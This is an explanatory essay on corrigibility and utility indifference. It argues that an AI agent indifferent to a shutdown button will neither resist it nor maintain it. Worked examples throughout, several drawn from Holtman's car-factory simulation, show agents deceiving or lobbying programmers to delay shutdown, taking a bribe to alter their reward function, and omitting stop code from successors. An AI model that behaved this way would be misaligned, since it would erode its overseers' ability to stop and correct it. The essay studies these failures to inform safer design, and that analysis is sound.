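# Indifference and active preservation: why an agent that does not care about a safety measure will not maintain it

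## Safety measures and three attitudes an agent can take to them

A safety measure is any feature that lets people stop, correct or check an AI agent, such as an off-switch or a log that engineers can read. Most theoretical work on such measures is about how to keep a capable agent from resisting them, for example by cutting a wire or persuading its operators not to use the switch. One proposal is to make the agent indifferent, so that it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone switches it off. Such an agent has no motive to resist the switch, but it also has no motive to repair it, maintain it or build one into the next machine it designs. Wires fail and new software replaces old, so a measure can disappear without anyone attacking it.

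### Why most goals give an agent a reason to stay on

The theory mostly models an agent as an expected-utility maximiser. Utility is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The agent picks the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Carrying it means staying dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 in any weather. Without it, getting wet is worth 0 and a dry, unburdened walk is worth 10, so leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker therefore takes the umbrella. If two acts tie for the highest total, the agent may pick either.

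Survival appears nowhere in that recipe, and yet a reason to survive tends to come out of it. Suppose a robot's only goal is to play good chess. A robot that is off plays no chess, so a plan in which someone switches it off scores badly, and a plan in which it first disables the switch scores better. That is the whole argument as Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, puts it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a version with a machine sent to fetch coffee, which Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes at length. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the general form: even an agent whose designers gave it no concern for its own survival will, under a fairly wide range of conditions, have reason to stay around as a means to whatever it does value. (To say that such a machine "wants" or "cares about" something is shorthand for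 how it ranks its options. No feelings need come into it.)

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) demonstrates this motive in a simulation of an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a "stop petrol car production" button, and loses 2 for each one afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of the sixth time step. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for a change in when the button is pressed. If one round of lobbying delays the press by one step, the agent gives up 2 points and gains about 10, because ten petrol cars earn 20 points and ten electric cars earn 10. The agent therefore lobbies. When each round can delay the press by a step and a half or more, people never press the button during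 the factory's 25-step life. When lobbying is less effective, people do press it, and the agent switches to electric cars as instructed, even though it worked to postpone the press.

This argument does not apply to MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which Thornley (2024) uses as a contrast in *The shutdown problem*. MuZero presumably doesn't know that people could shut it down, and couldn't stop them if it did. For agents that do know and could interfere, Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the argument needs more premises than it usually gets. An agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences. Staying on may serve one goal without serving the whole set, and nobody can tell whether it does without saying how much each goal weighs. The objection seems right as far as it goes, so the argument does not predict what every AI system will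 do. It does establish a default for single-minded maximisers that can reach their own off-switch, and designers have to address that default.

### The shutdown button and the meaning of "corrigible"

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the shutdown button in *Corrigibility* as a toy model and did not expect anyone to put a literal button on an advanced AI. Shutting a system down is a crude way to correct it, but they wanted the smallest formal case in which the difficulties of correction still appear. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such models to textbook physics exercises in which a perfect sphere rolls down a perfectly smooth slope. It also calls the name slightly regrettable. Shutdown was only a vivid example of the underlying puzzle, which was how an agent could let one more yes-or-no observation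 about what people want change its preferences, without fighting or faking the observation.

The broader property is corrigibility. On Soares and colleagues' definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists correction from outside, and at a minimum it must:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. refrain from manipulating or deceiving them;
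3. tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems.

An agent could meet the minimum requirements of tolerance and honesty by not interfering, but repairing and preserving safety measures require work. A machine that lets the wire to its shutdown button corrode is not corrigible, even though it has done nothing hostile.

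Much of the later literature has concentrated on the parts of corrigibility that require restraint. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley acknowledges in a footnote that corrigibility also includes repair and the building of new agents. Thorstad quotes the four-part definition but leaves repair and preservation out of the discussion. Dividing up a hard subject this way is sensible, but someone could solve the shutdown problem in this narrow sense without addressing repair and preservation, which make up half of corrigibility.

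For the formal treatment, Soares and colleagues use a model with three steps. The agent acts, it observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and it acts again. The programmers have a normal utility function, U_N, which is their first attempt at writing down what they want and may contain mistakes. They also have a shutdown utility function, U_S, which rewards shutting down safely. (How to write U_S is a hard problem that the model assumes away.) The task is to combine the two into a single utility function U that meets five desiderata:

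1. U gives the agent reason to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent them from pressing it.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself, or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. U gives it reason to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

An agent that assigns very high utility to shutdown but cannot press its own button might deliberately do harm so that the programmers press it. The ban on causing a press is meant to prevent this, even though a machine that turns itself off sounds harmless.

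This list no longer includes repair. None of the five desiderata requires the agent to fix or report a broken wire, and the three-step model contains no wire that could break. Preservation remains as desideratum 4, but it is in tension with desideratum 5 whenever a stoppable successor takes extra effort to build. Soares and colleagues noticed this and asked how much time and effort an agent should put into preserving its shutdown behaviour, but they left the question open.

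### Opposing a measure, being indifferent to it, wanting to keep it

In one of the paper's examples, an agent is starting a construction project and is about to write the software that will run the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but this would take programming time that it could have spent on building. Active preservation is an agent's willingness to give up some progress toward its ordinary goal to keep a safety measure working.

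| Attitude to the button | Someone is about to press it | Its wire breaks | The agent writes new machine software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes it | Stalls, deceives or blocks them if the gain outweighs the cost | Leaves the wire broken, and may hide the break | Leaves the shutdown code out, even if that takes some trouble |
| Indifferent to it | Carries on working; shuts down on the press | Leaves the wire broken if a repair costs anything | Leaves the shutdown code out if writing it costs anything |
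| Wants to keep it, and does not mind a press | Carries on working; shuts down on the press | Repairs the wire or reports the break, up to some price | Writes the shutdown code in, up to some price |

An indifferent agent and an agent that wants to keep its shutdown button behave the same way when someone reaches for the button. If engineers press it and the system stops, they have ruled out some kinds of opposition, but they still can't tell which of these two agents they built. The difference appears only when the safety measure needs the agent's help to keep working, and by then the measure may already have failed.

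An agent with the attitude in the bottom row is possible, at least in theory. Holtman adds a safety layer to a utility maximiser and proves, for a large class of toy universes without hostile forces, that the resulting agent has an incentive to protect key elements of that layer.

### Why indifference looked attractive

The case for indifference goes back to a scenario in *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). People have built an AI whose motivations they do not fully understand. They hope it will cooperate, but in case it doesn't, they have wired it to explosives and posted someone with a finger on the detonator. This protects them less than it seems to, because an AI that means to turn against them can first get control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong counts that as a slight additional difficulty for a very intelligent machine.

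Now suppose the AI is indifferent to the explosion but otherwise unchanged, so it values being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully. If it decides to defect, it will most likely not tamper with the detonator, since a plan with fewer steps has fewer ways to fail. The person in the room then sees the defection and presses the detonator.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates the arithmetic behind this with casino bets. A fair coin toss that pays $100 on one side and $10 on the other is worth $55 on average. A gambler should agree to cut the larger prize to $90 if that raises the chance of winning it to 75 per cent, because the new bet is worth $70. If both sides pay $100, the gambler no longer has a reason to pay to change the odds. Taking $10 out of one prize to raise the chance of winning the other to 75 per cent would turn a sure $100 into an average of $97.50.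 Similarly, an agent that expects equal value whether or not someone presses the button will not give up anything to influence the press.

Another attraction of the proposal was that designers needed to know little about the AI's values. To set the value of destruction equal to the value of defection by hand, they would have to know what defection is worth to the AI, and if they knew that, they could simply make defection worthless. With Armstrong's method, they instead pick a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, connect it to the explosives, and shift the AI's utilities so that both results have equal expected value. This requires access to the utility function but not an understanding of it. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) adapted the idea to corrections, describing agents that neither block nor encourage changes to their own values.

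An indifferent AI that skips any step that uses resources and gains it nothing will not seize the detonator. This is the appeal of indifference, but also its weakness, because the AI will not replace the detonator's dead battery for the same reason.

### Indifferent to the press, or indifferent to the button

An agent can be indifferent to a shutdown button in two ways. It may not care whether anyone presses the button, or it may not care whether the button exists and works, including the switch, wire and code that turn a press into a shutdown. Safety requires the first kind of indifference, but an agent with the second kind has no reason to maintain the button, so the button can stop working without the agent fixing it.

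Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, separates these by stating two goals. Under Goal 1, the AI should approve of having the shutdown function in its code, add one if it finds none, and preserve the behaviour in any successor it builds. Under Goal 2, it should try neither to prevent nor to cause a press of the shutdown button. The two goals are compatible, just as a good election official can keep the ballot boxes in repair without caring, in that role, who wins.

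Combining both goals in one utility function is harder, since a design can achieve either one and miss the other. The most obvious way to combine the programmers' two functions is to score the future by U_N if no one presses the button and by U_S if someone does. This agent has reason to keep its shutdown code and copy it into successors, because in any future where someone presses the button, it scores well only if it and its successors actually shut down. But one of the two branches will usually have higher expected utility, so the agent tries to take control of the button and steer towards that branch. If it favors the branch where no one presses, it may preserve its shutdown code perfectly while blocking access to the physical button or removing it.

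Utility indifference, the design that grew out of Armstrong's proposal, adjusts the agent's payoffs so that they are equal whether or not the shutdown button is pressed. In the form that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent has no incentive to change the chance of a press or to make sure that its successors obey one. According to *Human Control* (2023), utility-indifferent agents do not prepare for the possibility of a shutdown instruction, and may therefore construct subagents that resist correction.

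Some versions of indifference can lead an agent to remove a safety measure, not just neglect it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version in which shutting down earns the reward the system would expect once it has reached the point where people can press the shutdown button. The system gains nothing by resisting shutdown at that point, but it may still gain by never reaching it. It may therefore have an incentive, earlier on, to turn itself into an agent that has no shutdown button.

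## Why small costs and ties are enough to lose a measure

To an agent that maximises expected utility, a safety measure is one more piece of equipment, and the agent keeps it only if it is worth more than it costs. Two numbers determine its worth. One is the probability p that someone will use the measure. The other is the loss L that the measure would then avert, counted by the agent's own goal. If c is the upkeep cost in the same units, the agent keeps the measure when p × L is greater than c and lets it go when p × L is smaller. (Often upkeep only improves the odds that the measure works. If a repair raises them from 60 to 90 per cent, the repair is worth 0.3 × p × L.)

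Suppose an agent is writing control software for its cranes and measures everything in hours of building time. It estimates a 1 per cent chance that someone will press the shutdown button during the project, and under its goal, a crane that fails to halt counts as a loss of 500 hours. Stop code for the cranes is then worth 5 hours, so the agent will spend three hours writing it, but not six. If the loss L were zero, with everything else the same, the agent would not spend even three seconds on the code. This would hold even if a press were certain, because the probability is multiplied by a loss of zero.

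L measures the agent's loss. If a crane keeps moving and kills someone, the death adds to L only if the agent's goal counts it. Soares and colleagues proved that utility indifference effectively reduces L to zero, but L can also be small and above zero. An agent willing to spend at most two minutes writing the stop code will leave it out if it takes three. Making an agent care slightly about a measure therefore protects the measure only when the cost of keeping it is also slight.

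In Holtman's simulated car factory, the electric-car line will stop working at the tenth time step unless the agent protects it at the third step by giving up one petrol car, which is worth 2 points. After people press the button, only electric cars earn points, so the agent loses 10 points for each step without the line. An agent with no correction for the button lobbies to delay the press, but still protects the line because it expects to need it. The agent that Holtman made indifferent to the press does not protect the line. It builds petrol cars until the press, builds electric cars for three steps, and then does nothing for the rest of the run.

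### Losing a measure by neglect

The best-known way for this to happen is that the AI reuses the measure's parts. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, applies indifference to a shutdown button by placing the chance event on the button's wire, where it either lets the signal through or blocks it. The adjusted utilities cover that event but give the AI no reason to protect the wire, the button or anything else in the set-up. If the AI needs raw materials, it may take the whole set-up apart. Armstrong concluded that "indifference must be combined with more active measures", though he still considered it very valuable that the AI has no motive to attack the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* also treats it as realistic that an AI could gain slightly by putting a button's physical or computational resources to another use.

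An agent needs even less of a motive to disable the button by accident. Suppose it is digging foundations and the button's cable runs through the site. The agent will pay for a survey to avoid cutting the power line, because its project needs power. It has no such reason to look for the button's cable or, if it finds the cable, to dig around it.

Wear can disable a safety measure without the agent doing anything. Batteries run down, security certificates expire, and the disk that holds an audit log fills up. A rule against tampering with safety measures would not help, because the agent hasn't tampered with anything.

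A measure can also be missing from the next version of a system. Armstrong acknowledges in a footnote that an indifferent agent might not preserve the parts that let people update its values, or might create subagents without them. Holtman found a subtler omission that affects even agents with some reason to build stoppable machines. Suppose the factory agent sets up a separate line, run by a subagent, that makes only petrol engines. The goal that takes over after the press penalises finished petrol cars but does not count engines. The agent therefore incurs no penalty if nobody can stop the engine line, so it has no incentive to include a stop function. People would presumably want the engines to stop too, but L contains only what the designers thought to put into it.

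Finally, a measure can become ineffective even though it still works. If an agent moves its work from one machine to twenty, the off switch on the first machine still turns that machine off, but the work continues on the others. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technologies, identifies this as a basic difficulty with AI agents: stopping an activity in one place may leave it running elsewhere.

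### Ties

When a measure neither helps nor hinders an agent's goal, that goal cannot determine whether the agent keeps it. Holtman's simulations show that a 1 per cent change in output during a single time step is enough to break this tie. In one set of runs, the agent can press its button or disable it at the third time step, and Holtman varies how many cars it can build while doing so. If output in that step drops by 1 per cent, the agent leaves the button alone. If output rises by 1 per cent, the agent either presses the button or disables it, with no preference between the two. If output stays the same, the simulator lists all three options as equally good.

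*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* points out that if designers keep an agent exactly indifferent, its choice will often be undefined. Some detail of the program will then settle the choice, such as the order in which it lists the options, so the options need not be equally likely. For example, a program that picks the shortest of several equally good plans would tend to leave out stop code, because including it adds steps.

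Designers could write a tie-breaking rule instead. Holtman uses one that requires the agent, when choosing among equally good actions, to pick one that leaves its reward function (the formula that scores its actions) unchanged, if there is one. Without this rule, the agent might replace the function with another that leads to the same behaviour, which would complicate the proofs. A similar rule in favour of safety measures would have no downside, so there is no good reason to omit it.

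The tie-breaking rule would rarely apply, though, because outside a toy model one plan almost always uses a little more time, memory or electricity than the other, and that difference settles the choice. A designer could widen the rule so that the agent treats any difference of less than a minute as a tie. That would work, but the agent would then be willing to delay its ordinary goal by up to a minute to keep the measure, which is active preservation.

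The agent could ask people to break ties, but an agent that is exactly indifferent to shutdown faces a tie between shutting down and its best alternative whenever both are available. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* notes in a footnote that such an agent would have to defer to people every time, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy. Limiting the questions to ties about upkeep would make them less frequent, but people would then not be asked about most losses, because most of the choices that lose a measure are not ties.

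### Fifty redesigns

A small chance of losing a measure becomes a large one when the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. Suppose an agent repeatedly redesigns its software, and each redesign independently has a 5 per cent chance of dropping the shutdown code. The code then has a 95 per cent chance of surviving one redesign, about a 49 per cent chance of surviving fourteen (0.95^14), and about an 8 per cent chance of surviving fifty (0.95^50).

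| Chance that a redesign drops the measure | Survives 10 | Survives 50 | Survives 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

For an indifferent agent, a 5 per cent chance of losing the code in each redesign may be too low. Such an agent drops the code whenever leaving it out is even slightly easier, so the figure assumes that keeping it is the easiest option in nearly every redesign. The calculation also simplifies by treating the redesigns as independent. A component that the agent copies without looking at it could survive hundreds of redesigns and then disappear in the first one that moves to new hardware. Finally, the calculation assumes that lost code stays lost. This is reasonable if nobody intervenes, because an agent with no reason to keep the code has no reason to put it back.

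By contrast, an agent that values the code more than every upkeep cost it meets will choose to keep it all fifty times, so only a mistake can remove it. If the agent makes such a mistake in one redesign out of a thousand, the code has about a 95 per cent chance of surviving all fifty.

The condition has to hold for *every* cost, because an agent that would accept the average cost can still lose the measure in a single redesign where the cost is too high. Suppose that the cost of upkeep is usually low, but that each redesign has a 2 per cent chance of raising it above what the agent will accept. The code then has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving fifty redesigns.

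Holtman's simulation gives an example of such a limit. The factory agent has some reason to protect its reward function, even though it will not protect the electric-car line. Holtman has a visitor, the Bribal Cat, offer the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the term that makes it indifferent to the button. The agent turns down four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying to delay the button press. Holtman then adds a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function. At 2 points per petrol car, the penalty should raise the bribe needed by 5,000 cars, and the agent does refuse 5,004 cars and accept 5,006.

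A very large penalty can make an agent give up too much to protect its reward function. Holtman warns that in a world as complicated as ours, an agent with too high a penalty would divert a lot of resources into guarding the function against unlikely hazards such as giant meteorites. Anyone could also extort two cars from it by threatening to alter the function, even if the threat was not very credible. Soares and colleagues similarly reject preservation "at all costs" because the agent would use valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down.

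### How far inertia protects a measure

Removing a safety measure also takes work, which is why Armstrong expected an indifferent AI to leave the detonator alone. If a shutdown switch sits in a locked steel cabinet and the agent has plenty of steel, the switch is probably safe.

Designers can strengthen this effect. Holtman recommends building the button so that pressing or disabling it would take substantial physical resources. In Holtman's sketch of one such design, an operations centre run by people regularly sends the agent a message, signed with a secret key, permitting it to continue with its normal goal. If the messages stop arriving, the agent treats this as a press of the button. To disable the button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key, but an indifferent agent could get any benefit of doing so with fewer resources by making cars.

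This design also deals with some kinds of wear. If the link to the operations centre fails, the agent stops its normal work, so people have good reason to notice and repair the link, whereas a corroded wire in an ordinary button leaves them unable to stop the agent. The remaining weak point is the code that checks for the messages, which Holtman relies on the agent to preserve because it has an incentive to protect its reward function. A separate machine that the agent built without the check would keep running even if the link failed.

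Inertia favors whatever happens when nobody makes an effort. A switch already bolted to a wall stays there, but a battery goes flat, and a program that the agent has yet to write will have no stop function unless somebody adds one. So inertia is a good reason to expect old, durable hardware to survive, but it gives us little reason to expect new systems to include safety measures.

People can sometimes make keeping a safety measure the easiest option. If an agent buys its components on the open market, Holtman suggests, society could make sure that those with built-in stop functions are always cheaper. An indifferent agent would then choose them to save money. A standard software template that already includes the stop function would have a similar effect. Both approaches work only while the agent uses other people's parts, and it will stop doing so once it can make cheaper ones itself.

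Holtman also argues, more hopefully, that capable agents will usually want to control the sub-agents they build. An agent in an unpredictable world doesn't know which tasks it will need done later, so a sub-agent it can stop and redirect is more useful to it than one it can't. Holtman expects this incentive to be enough in practice, but welcomes additional safeguards. The incentive gives the agent a reason to write stop functions, and so a value of L above zero. But the agent only needs to be able to stop its sub-agents itself. It gains nothing more by connecting them to the people's button, so if the main agent breaks down or ignores a command, people may have no way to stop its sub-agents.

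### People as the maintainers

Ordinary machines have no attitude to their safety features, so people have to maintain those features. Perez recounts that in 1893 the United States Congress required railroads to fit trains with continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the speed. Railway staff inspect and repair these brakes, and the law can punish a company that lets them fail. By this reasoning, an indifferent AI is no worse than a locomotive, and its owners should maintain its off-switch as they would any other equipment.

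Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an AI system at each site where people can halt it, and argues that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. Such controls exist for systems built around a language model. The model can only produce requests, such as to send an email, and a conventional program carries them out. People can halt that program by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. They can also test these controls on a schedule without the model's help. Assigning the upkeep to the agent as part of its job may also work, but then its goal rewards upkeep and it is no longer indifferent to the measure.

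The railway comparison works best when the hardware is fixed, redesigns are rare and inspectors can see the parts. It is less reassuring for AI systems that lack one of these features. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that AI has no actual red button. A company can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run across many computers.

People are also unreliable at maintaining things they seldom use. Perez cites research showing that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely requires action, as they do when watching over an emergency stop. Legal pressure is also weak. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping.

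The comparison fails altogether when the machine designs its own replacement. A locomotive doesn't build its replacement, so inspectors can work through the fleet at their own pace. The invented agent drops its shutdown code in 5 per cent of redesigns. If people check every version and restore the code in nine out of ten cases where it is missing, the chance of an uncorrected loss falls to 0.5 per cent per redesign. The code then has about a 78 per cent chance of getting through fifty redesigns without an uncorrected loss.

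If people can check only every tenth version, the code is still there just before a check only 60 per cent of the time, even if they never miss an omission. If the agent speeds up and produces a hundred versions between checks, the figure is 0.6 per cent. People could limit the agent to the pace of their inspections, or keep it from writing the programs that hold the passwords and accounts. Either restriction gives up some of the speed that made the agent attractive for writing software.

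## How utility indifference cancels the agent's reason to stay stoppable

Utility indifference adjusts a single term in an agent's utility function so that the agent loses no utility if its shutdown function is missing. Soares and colleagues traced this effect in a three-step model small enough to work through by hand.

The agent first takes an action *a*, such as laying bricks for a morning, creating a new control program or lying to the programmers. This action may change the chance that the programmers press the button. The agent chooses *a* by its expected utility, counting both the case where they press the button and the case where they don't. Its choice therefore depends on the utility function U used in this calculation.

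### A fixed payoff for shutting down

Suppose U equals U_N when nobody presses the button and U_S when somebody does, and suppose U_S assigns a fixed payoff c to shutting down and a smaller payoff to carrying on. U_S alone ranks shutting down above carrying on whether c is 1 or a million. The size of c matters once U_S is combined with U_N, because the agent can then compare c with what it would get by staying on under U_N.

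Take an agent that expects 100 from its project if nobody presses the button. If it behaves honestly, there is a 10 per cent chance of a press. It could also deceive the programmers, which costs it 1 but cuts the chance of a press to 2 per cent. With c at 80, honesty is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98 and deception is worth 0.98 × 99 + 0.02 × 80 = 98.62, so the agent deceives them. With c at 90, honesty is worth 99 and deception 98.82, so it doesn't. In general, this agent deceives the programmers when

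0.08 × (99 − c) > 0.9 × 1.

The left side is the gain from deception, which adds 8 percentage points to the chance of earning 99 instead of c. The right side is the cost, which is 1 unit of utility in the 90 per cent of cases where nobody would have pressed anyway. The two sides are equal when c is 87.75. Soares and colleagues prove the general version as their Theorem 1. For any act that lowers the chance of a press at some cost in U_N, there is a value of c below which the agent prefers that act.

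Their Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, where the payoff is too high. Suppose the same agent can alarm the programmers, which again lowers its utility by 1 but raises the chance that they press the button to 60 per cent. It will do this if c is above 100.8.

When c is between 87.75 and 100.8, the agent has no reason to use either trick. But if each trick reduces the agent's utility by 0.01 instead of 1, that safe range shrinks to between about 99.88 and 100.01. A more capable agent will presumably find ways to influence people that use up less utility, so c has to be ever closer to 100, the utility the agent can get when nobody presses the button.

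Designers could therefore set c to exactly 100 if they knew that figure when they built the agent and if it never changed. Soares and colleagues point out that neither is likely. In their example, an agent starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. It can now do far more for U_N, but the payoff for shutting down hasn't changed, so it gains a reason to prevent a button press. An agent that suffers a large loss gains a reason to cause one.

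### Letting the payoff follow the agent's prospects

Utility indifference replaces the fixed number with a formula:

- U = U_N if nobody presses the button
- U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does
- f(a) = E[U_N | unpressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

E[U_N | unpressed; a] is the expected value of U_N if the agent takes act *a* and nobody then presses the button. The first part of f is a bonus that makes up for everything the agent would have gained by staying on, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second part is a penalty equal to what the agent expects to gain under U_S, which removes its reason to cause a press. Both parts depend on *a*, so the adjustment changes with the agent's prospects. After a lottery win, the bonus rises by as much as the prospects do.

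The definition looks circular. To calculate f, one needs to know what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. The circle turns out to be harmless because f depends only on the first act. By the time the agent chooses its second act, f is a constant that adds the same amount to every option, so it can't affect which option is best. For the same reason, an agent that sees a press goes on to do whatever U_S ranks highest, and shuts down. (An agent that acts many times needs a bonus and a penalty for every possible history of acts and observations, which the three-step model leaves out.)

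Armstrong's original 2010 version makes the same two corrections for every possible history up to the chance event that triggers the explosives. Armstrong noticed that if the AI works out beforehand that one outcome of the event is impossible, the correction requires averaging utility over a set of worlds with probability zero, which means dividing zero by zero. This was one reason Armstrong suggested using a quantum measurement, whose outcome the AI can't work out in advance.

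*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates the formula with another casino game. The player splits $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets. Before the toss, the attendant tops up the blue box to match the red one. A player who puts $60 in red and $40 in blue gets $60 either way, so the best plan is to put all $100 in red. The player no longer cares how the coin lands, as the casino intended, but also has no reason to put any money in the blue box.

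### The two theorems

To prove that the agent behaves like this player, let v_N(a) = E[U_N | unpressed; a] and v_S(a) = E[U_S | pressed; a], so that f(a) = v_N(a) − v_S(a). Let p be the chance of a press after act *a*.

- If nobody presses, the agent expects v_N(a).
- If somebody presses, it expects v_S(a) + f(a) = v_S(a) + v_N(a) − v_S(a) = v_N(a).
- Overall, it expects (1 − p) × v_N(a) + p × v_N(a) = v_N(a).

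The agent therefore ranks its first acts by v_N alone, preferring whichever act has the higher v_N (Soares and colleagues' Theorem 4). The probability p no longer affects the ranking, so the agent won't give up any U_N to make a press more or less likely, which is what designers wanted. But v_S no longer affects the ranking either, and it was the only term in the calculation that depended on whether the agent could still shut down properly.

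Theorem 6 follows at once. Suppose act *a* is better than act *b* by ε under v_N, and worse than *b* by δ under v_S. The agent values the acts at v_N(a) and v_N(b), and δ does not enter the comparison, so it takes *a* no matter how small ε is or how large δ is.

Soares and colleagues apply this to the agent that is about to write control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Even if the programmers have carefully written U_S to heavily penalise any crane movement after the shutdown button is pressed, the agent will not delay the building work or use any extra computing power to make the cranes halt.

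Suppose that writing the shutdown code takes enough programming time to lower the agent's expected U_N from 100 to 99.9. Suppose also that if somebody presses the button, U_S is 0 when the machines halt and −1000 when they don't.

| | Leave the code out | Write the code |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 100 | 99.9 |
| U_S if somebody presses | −1000 | 0 |
| Adjustment f | 1100 | 99.9 |
| Total if somebody presses (U_S + f) | 100 | 99.9 |
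| Value to the agent, at any chance of a press | 100 | 99.9 |

The agent leaves the code out. This lowers its utility under U_S by 1000, but the penalty part of f changes by 1000 in the agent's favour and the bonus part grows by 0.1. So the agent gains 0.1 overall, even when people press the button and the cranes keep moving.

A larger penalty in U_S would not help. If the programmers changed −1000 to −1,000,000, f would rise to 1,000,100 and the agent would still value leaving the code out at 100. Making a button press more likely would not help either. An agent that is 99 per cent sure that someone will press the button this afternoon, and that knows what the cranes will do then, still won't give up the 0.1. The problem can also arise when the agent does shut down. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* considers an AI that coordinates drones, whose designers would prefer that it land them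 before it switches off rather than let them fall out of the sky. If preparing for safe landings would set back the AI's ordinary goal at all, it won't prepare for them.

### What happens if the adjustment stays fixed

The trouble comes from recalculating f for each act. Suppose designers instead calculate it once and fix it at 99.9, the right figure for an agent that writes the code. Writing the code is then worth 99.9 whether or not anyone presses. Leaving it out is worth 100 if nobody presses, and −1000 + 99.9 = −900.1 if somebody does. With a chance p of a press, that averages 100 − 1000.1 × p, which falls below 99.9 once p passes about 1 in 10,000. At a chance of 1 in 100, leaving the code out is worth only about 90. This agent writes the code in any realistic case, because a press that its machines can't obey would leave it with −900.1.

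An agent with that motive could instead leave out the code and make sure that nobody presses the button. If guaranteeing this by distracting the programmers or unplugging the button uses up 0.05 of its utility, it ends up with 99.95, which is more than the 99.9 it would get by writing the code. With the fixed adjustment, the agent will give up some utility either to prepare for a press or to prevent one, and it picks whichever uses up less.

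The agent's indifference also ends when its prospects change, as in the lottery example. If the agent has written the code and then wins a contract worth another 50, staying on is worth 149.9 and a press is still worth 99.9. With a 1 per cent chance of a press, the agent will give up as much as 0.5 to rule it out. If it had lost 50 instead, it would have a reason to get itself switched off. Recalculating f removes both motives, but it also removes the motive to write the code.

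### Why a better formula would not repair this

Soares and colleagues doubted that a better f could keep the agent from interfering with the button and still make it write the code. They thought that compensating the agent for damage that only matters after a press is close to the core of the method. They traced the failure to a conflict between two of their desiderata, and that conflict doesn't depend on any particular formula.

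Desideratum 5 requires the agent to otherwise maximise U_N. On a strict reading, this means that until somebody presses the button, the agent does whatever a pure U_N-maximiser would do. On the building site, that means taking the option worth 100 over the one worth 99.9. Desideratum 4 requires the agent to have reason to build only machines that obey shutdown commands, and such an agent takes the option worth 99.9. No agent can do both in this case, however its designers arrange the payoffs. An agent can meet both desiderata only where making machines stoppable leaves U_N unchanged or increases it.

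Soares and colleagues' Theorem 5 is that a utility-indifferent agent chooses its first act exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it believed that nobody was going to press the button. (An ordinary U_N-maximiser that expected a press would try to stop it.) The agent doesn't hold this false belief and may estimate the chance of a press accurately, but the estimate has no effect on its first act. A walker who is certain of a dry day doesn't worry about rain and doesn't pack an umbrella, however unpleasant a soaking would be. Similarly, an agent that acts as if nobody will press the button has no reason either to prevent a press or to keep the button working.

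The conflict extends beyond shutdown. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) generalize the compensation to any agent that pursues one goal until a certain time and another afterwards. At the changeover, the agent receives a corrective reward equal to what it could have expected under the old goal minus what it expects under the new one. They prove that the agent then perfectly pursues the old goal until the changeover and the new one from then on.

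A robot at a concert venue illustrates this. Early in the evening, the robot stands at the door and gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink. It loses a point if it asks for identification. A human checks its decisions 1 per cent of the time, and it loses a point if the check finds a mistake. Later, it works at the bar, where it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each drink it serves to someone without one. Half the people at the door are adults, and the robot judges this correctly from their looks two times out of three. If it maximises the total reward from both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband. That earns it 0.99 points per person, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to those who look old enough.

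The corrective reward cancels whatever the robot would gain at the bar from its choices at the door, so the robot goes back to judging people by their looks. The method succeeds here without anyone having to define "cheating at the door". But it also cancels the benefit of preparation. If the robot could spend a minute of its time at the door fetching ice for the bar, it wouldn't, because the correction would cancel that gain too.

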